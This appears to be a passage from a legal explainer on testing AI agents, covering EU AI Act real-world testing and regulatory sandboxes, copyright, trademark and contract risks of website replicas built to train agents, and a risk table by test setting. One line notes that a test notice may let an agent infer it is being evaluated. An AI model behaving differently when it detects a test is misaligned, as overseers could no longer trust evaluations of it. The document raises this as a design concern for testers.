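| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

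Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 took effect on schedule. As a result, until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring agent in the EU without meeting the high-risk requirements, but it needs approval to test one under Article 60. The rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, so it is unclear how strictly authorities can enforce Article 60.

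### Regulatory and technical sandboxes

The regulatory sandboxes in Article 57 have little in common with technical sandboxes, which a tester can build without permission. The European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* explains that in a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. The sandbox can be physical, digital or a mix of the two, and can include tests in real-world conditions, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

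An agent that sorts invented applications on an isolated computer is only in a technical sandbox. If it sorts real applications under a plan agreed with the authority, it is in a regulatory sandbox, even if it has full internet access. The authority's supervision doesn't prevent the agent from emailing the wrong applicant.

A company in a regulatory sandbox gets advice and some legal protection. If it follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the AI Act. It still has to pay for any damage it causes to outsiders. The authority also can't give it permission to enter other companies' websites.

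The EU AI Act lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data in a regulatory sandbox, but this processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). That condition would be easier to meet in a replay of old records than in a live trial.

Few companies may be able to use these arrangements soon. When the European Parliamentary Research Service published *AI regulatory sandboxes* in April 2026, the Commission still had to adopt detailed rules. Its researchers also warned that companies might choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. The July amendments allow the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox for agents that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That sandbox could suit developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although small and medium-sized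 companies get priority.

### Copying a website

In the summer of 2025, United Airlines' lawyers found a nearly perfect copy of the airline's website, including its name, logo and booking menus. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) reports that they sent a takedown notice alleging copyright infringement. Div Garg, whose company had built the replica to train AI agents, promptly renamed it "Fly Unified". Garg also led the work on REAL, which includes the renamed site.

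A takedown notice is only an accusation, so the episode doesn't show that the replica was illegal. The new name also addressed a different problem from the one in the notice. Trademark law is mainly meant to prevent people from confusing one business with another, and a different name makes that confusion less likely. Copyright protects original text, pictures and code regardless of the site's name.

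Copyright gives much less protection to how a site works. US law excludes any "method of operation". In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this to a spreadsheet's menu commands, which a competitor had copied so that users wouldn't have to learn new ones. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case, which left the ruling in place without making it binding nationwide. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality, though it had held in 2010 that a screen design can be protected if it is original enough.

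A builder takes less legal risk by copying a site's behaviour than by copying its appearance. A replica can have the same calendar, error messages and order of steps as a restaurant site but use new code, invented restaurants and its own pictures. If a test depends on a close visual match, the builder may need permission.

The site's owner may not be able to give permission to copy everything on it. Restaurants often own the photographs on a booking site, and customers may own the reviews they wrote. In the EU, a separate right can protect a large database, such as a list of every restaurant in a city, even if each entry is only a fact.

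US builders of replicas could argue that their copying is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the builder took and the effect on the market for the original. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found it fair for Google to copy about 11,500 lines of code so that programmers could use familiar commands on a new platform. A replica for testing agents also has a different purpose from the original, since nobody can book a real flight on the replica Fly Unified. But a builder who copies whole pages and sells the replica to AI companies has a weaker argument, especially if website owners start to license copies for the same use. No court appears to have decided a case about a replica made for testing agents.

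Trademark risk depends heavily on who can see the replica. If a copy of an airline's website runs offline in a laboratory, nobody will mistake it for the real one. But a traveller might find a copy on the public internet through a search engine and type in her password. A builder can prevent this by using an invented name, putting a clear notice on every page and blocking search engines. The agent may infer from the notice that it is in a test, so password-protecting the whole site is better when evaluation awareness matters.

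The terms of the site being replicated may forbid copying. US courts disagree about whether a site can enforce such a term over material that copyright already covers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics site's contract claim because it amounted to a copyright claim, and the site didn't own the copyright.

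### The rules in each test setting

| Setting | Visiting the site | Reading traffic | Personal data | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Matters only while someone makes the recording | Low risk if the recorder uses its own browser | Remove names and messages before sharing | The main risk, since each saved page is a full copy |
| Replica | Matters while the builder studies the original | Low risk; all the traffic is the tester's | Little risk with invented data | Low for behaviour; higher for text, pictures and logos |
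| Live site, reading only | Low risk on US public pages; higher with an account or after a refusal | Low risk in the tester's own browser | Recordings may include outsiders' details | Screenshots are copies, so publishing them adds risk |
| Live site, final request blocked | Accounts bring terms of service, which may ban agents or false details | Blocking one's own request is fine; get consent before recording calls | As above, plus any messages from staff | As above |
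| Real users | The user may be the one who accesses the site; unclear if the browser runs on the developer's servers | Needs the user's consent, and in some places the other person's | GDPR applies in the EU; unreleased high-risk systems also need approval and consent | Matters if the company keeps or publishes copies of pages |
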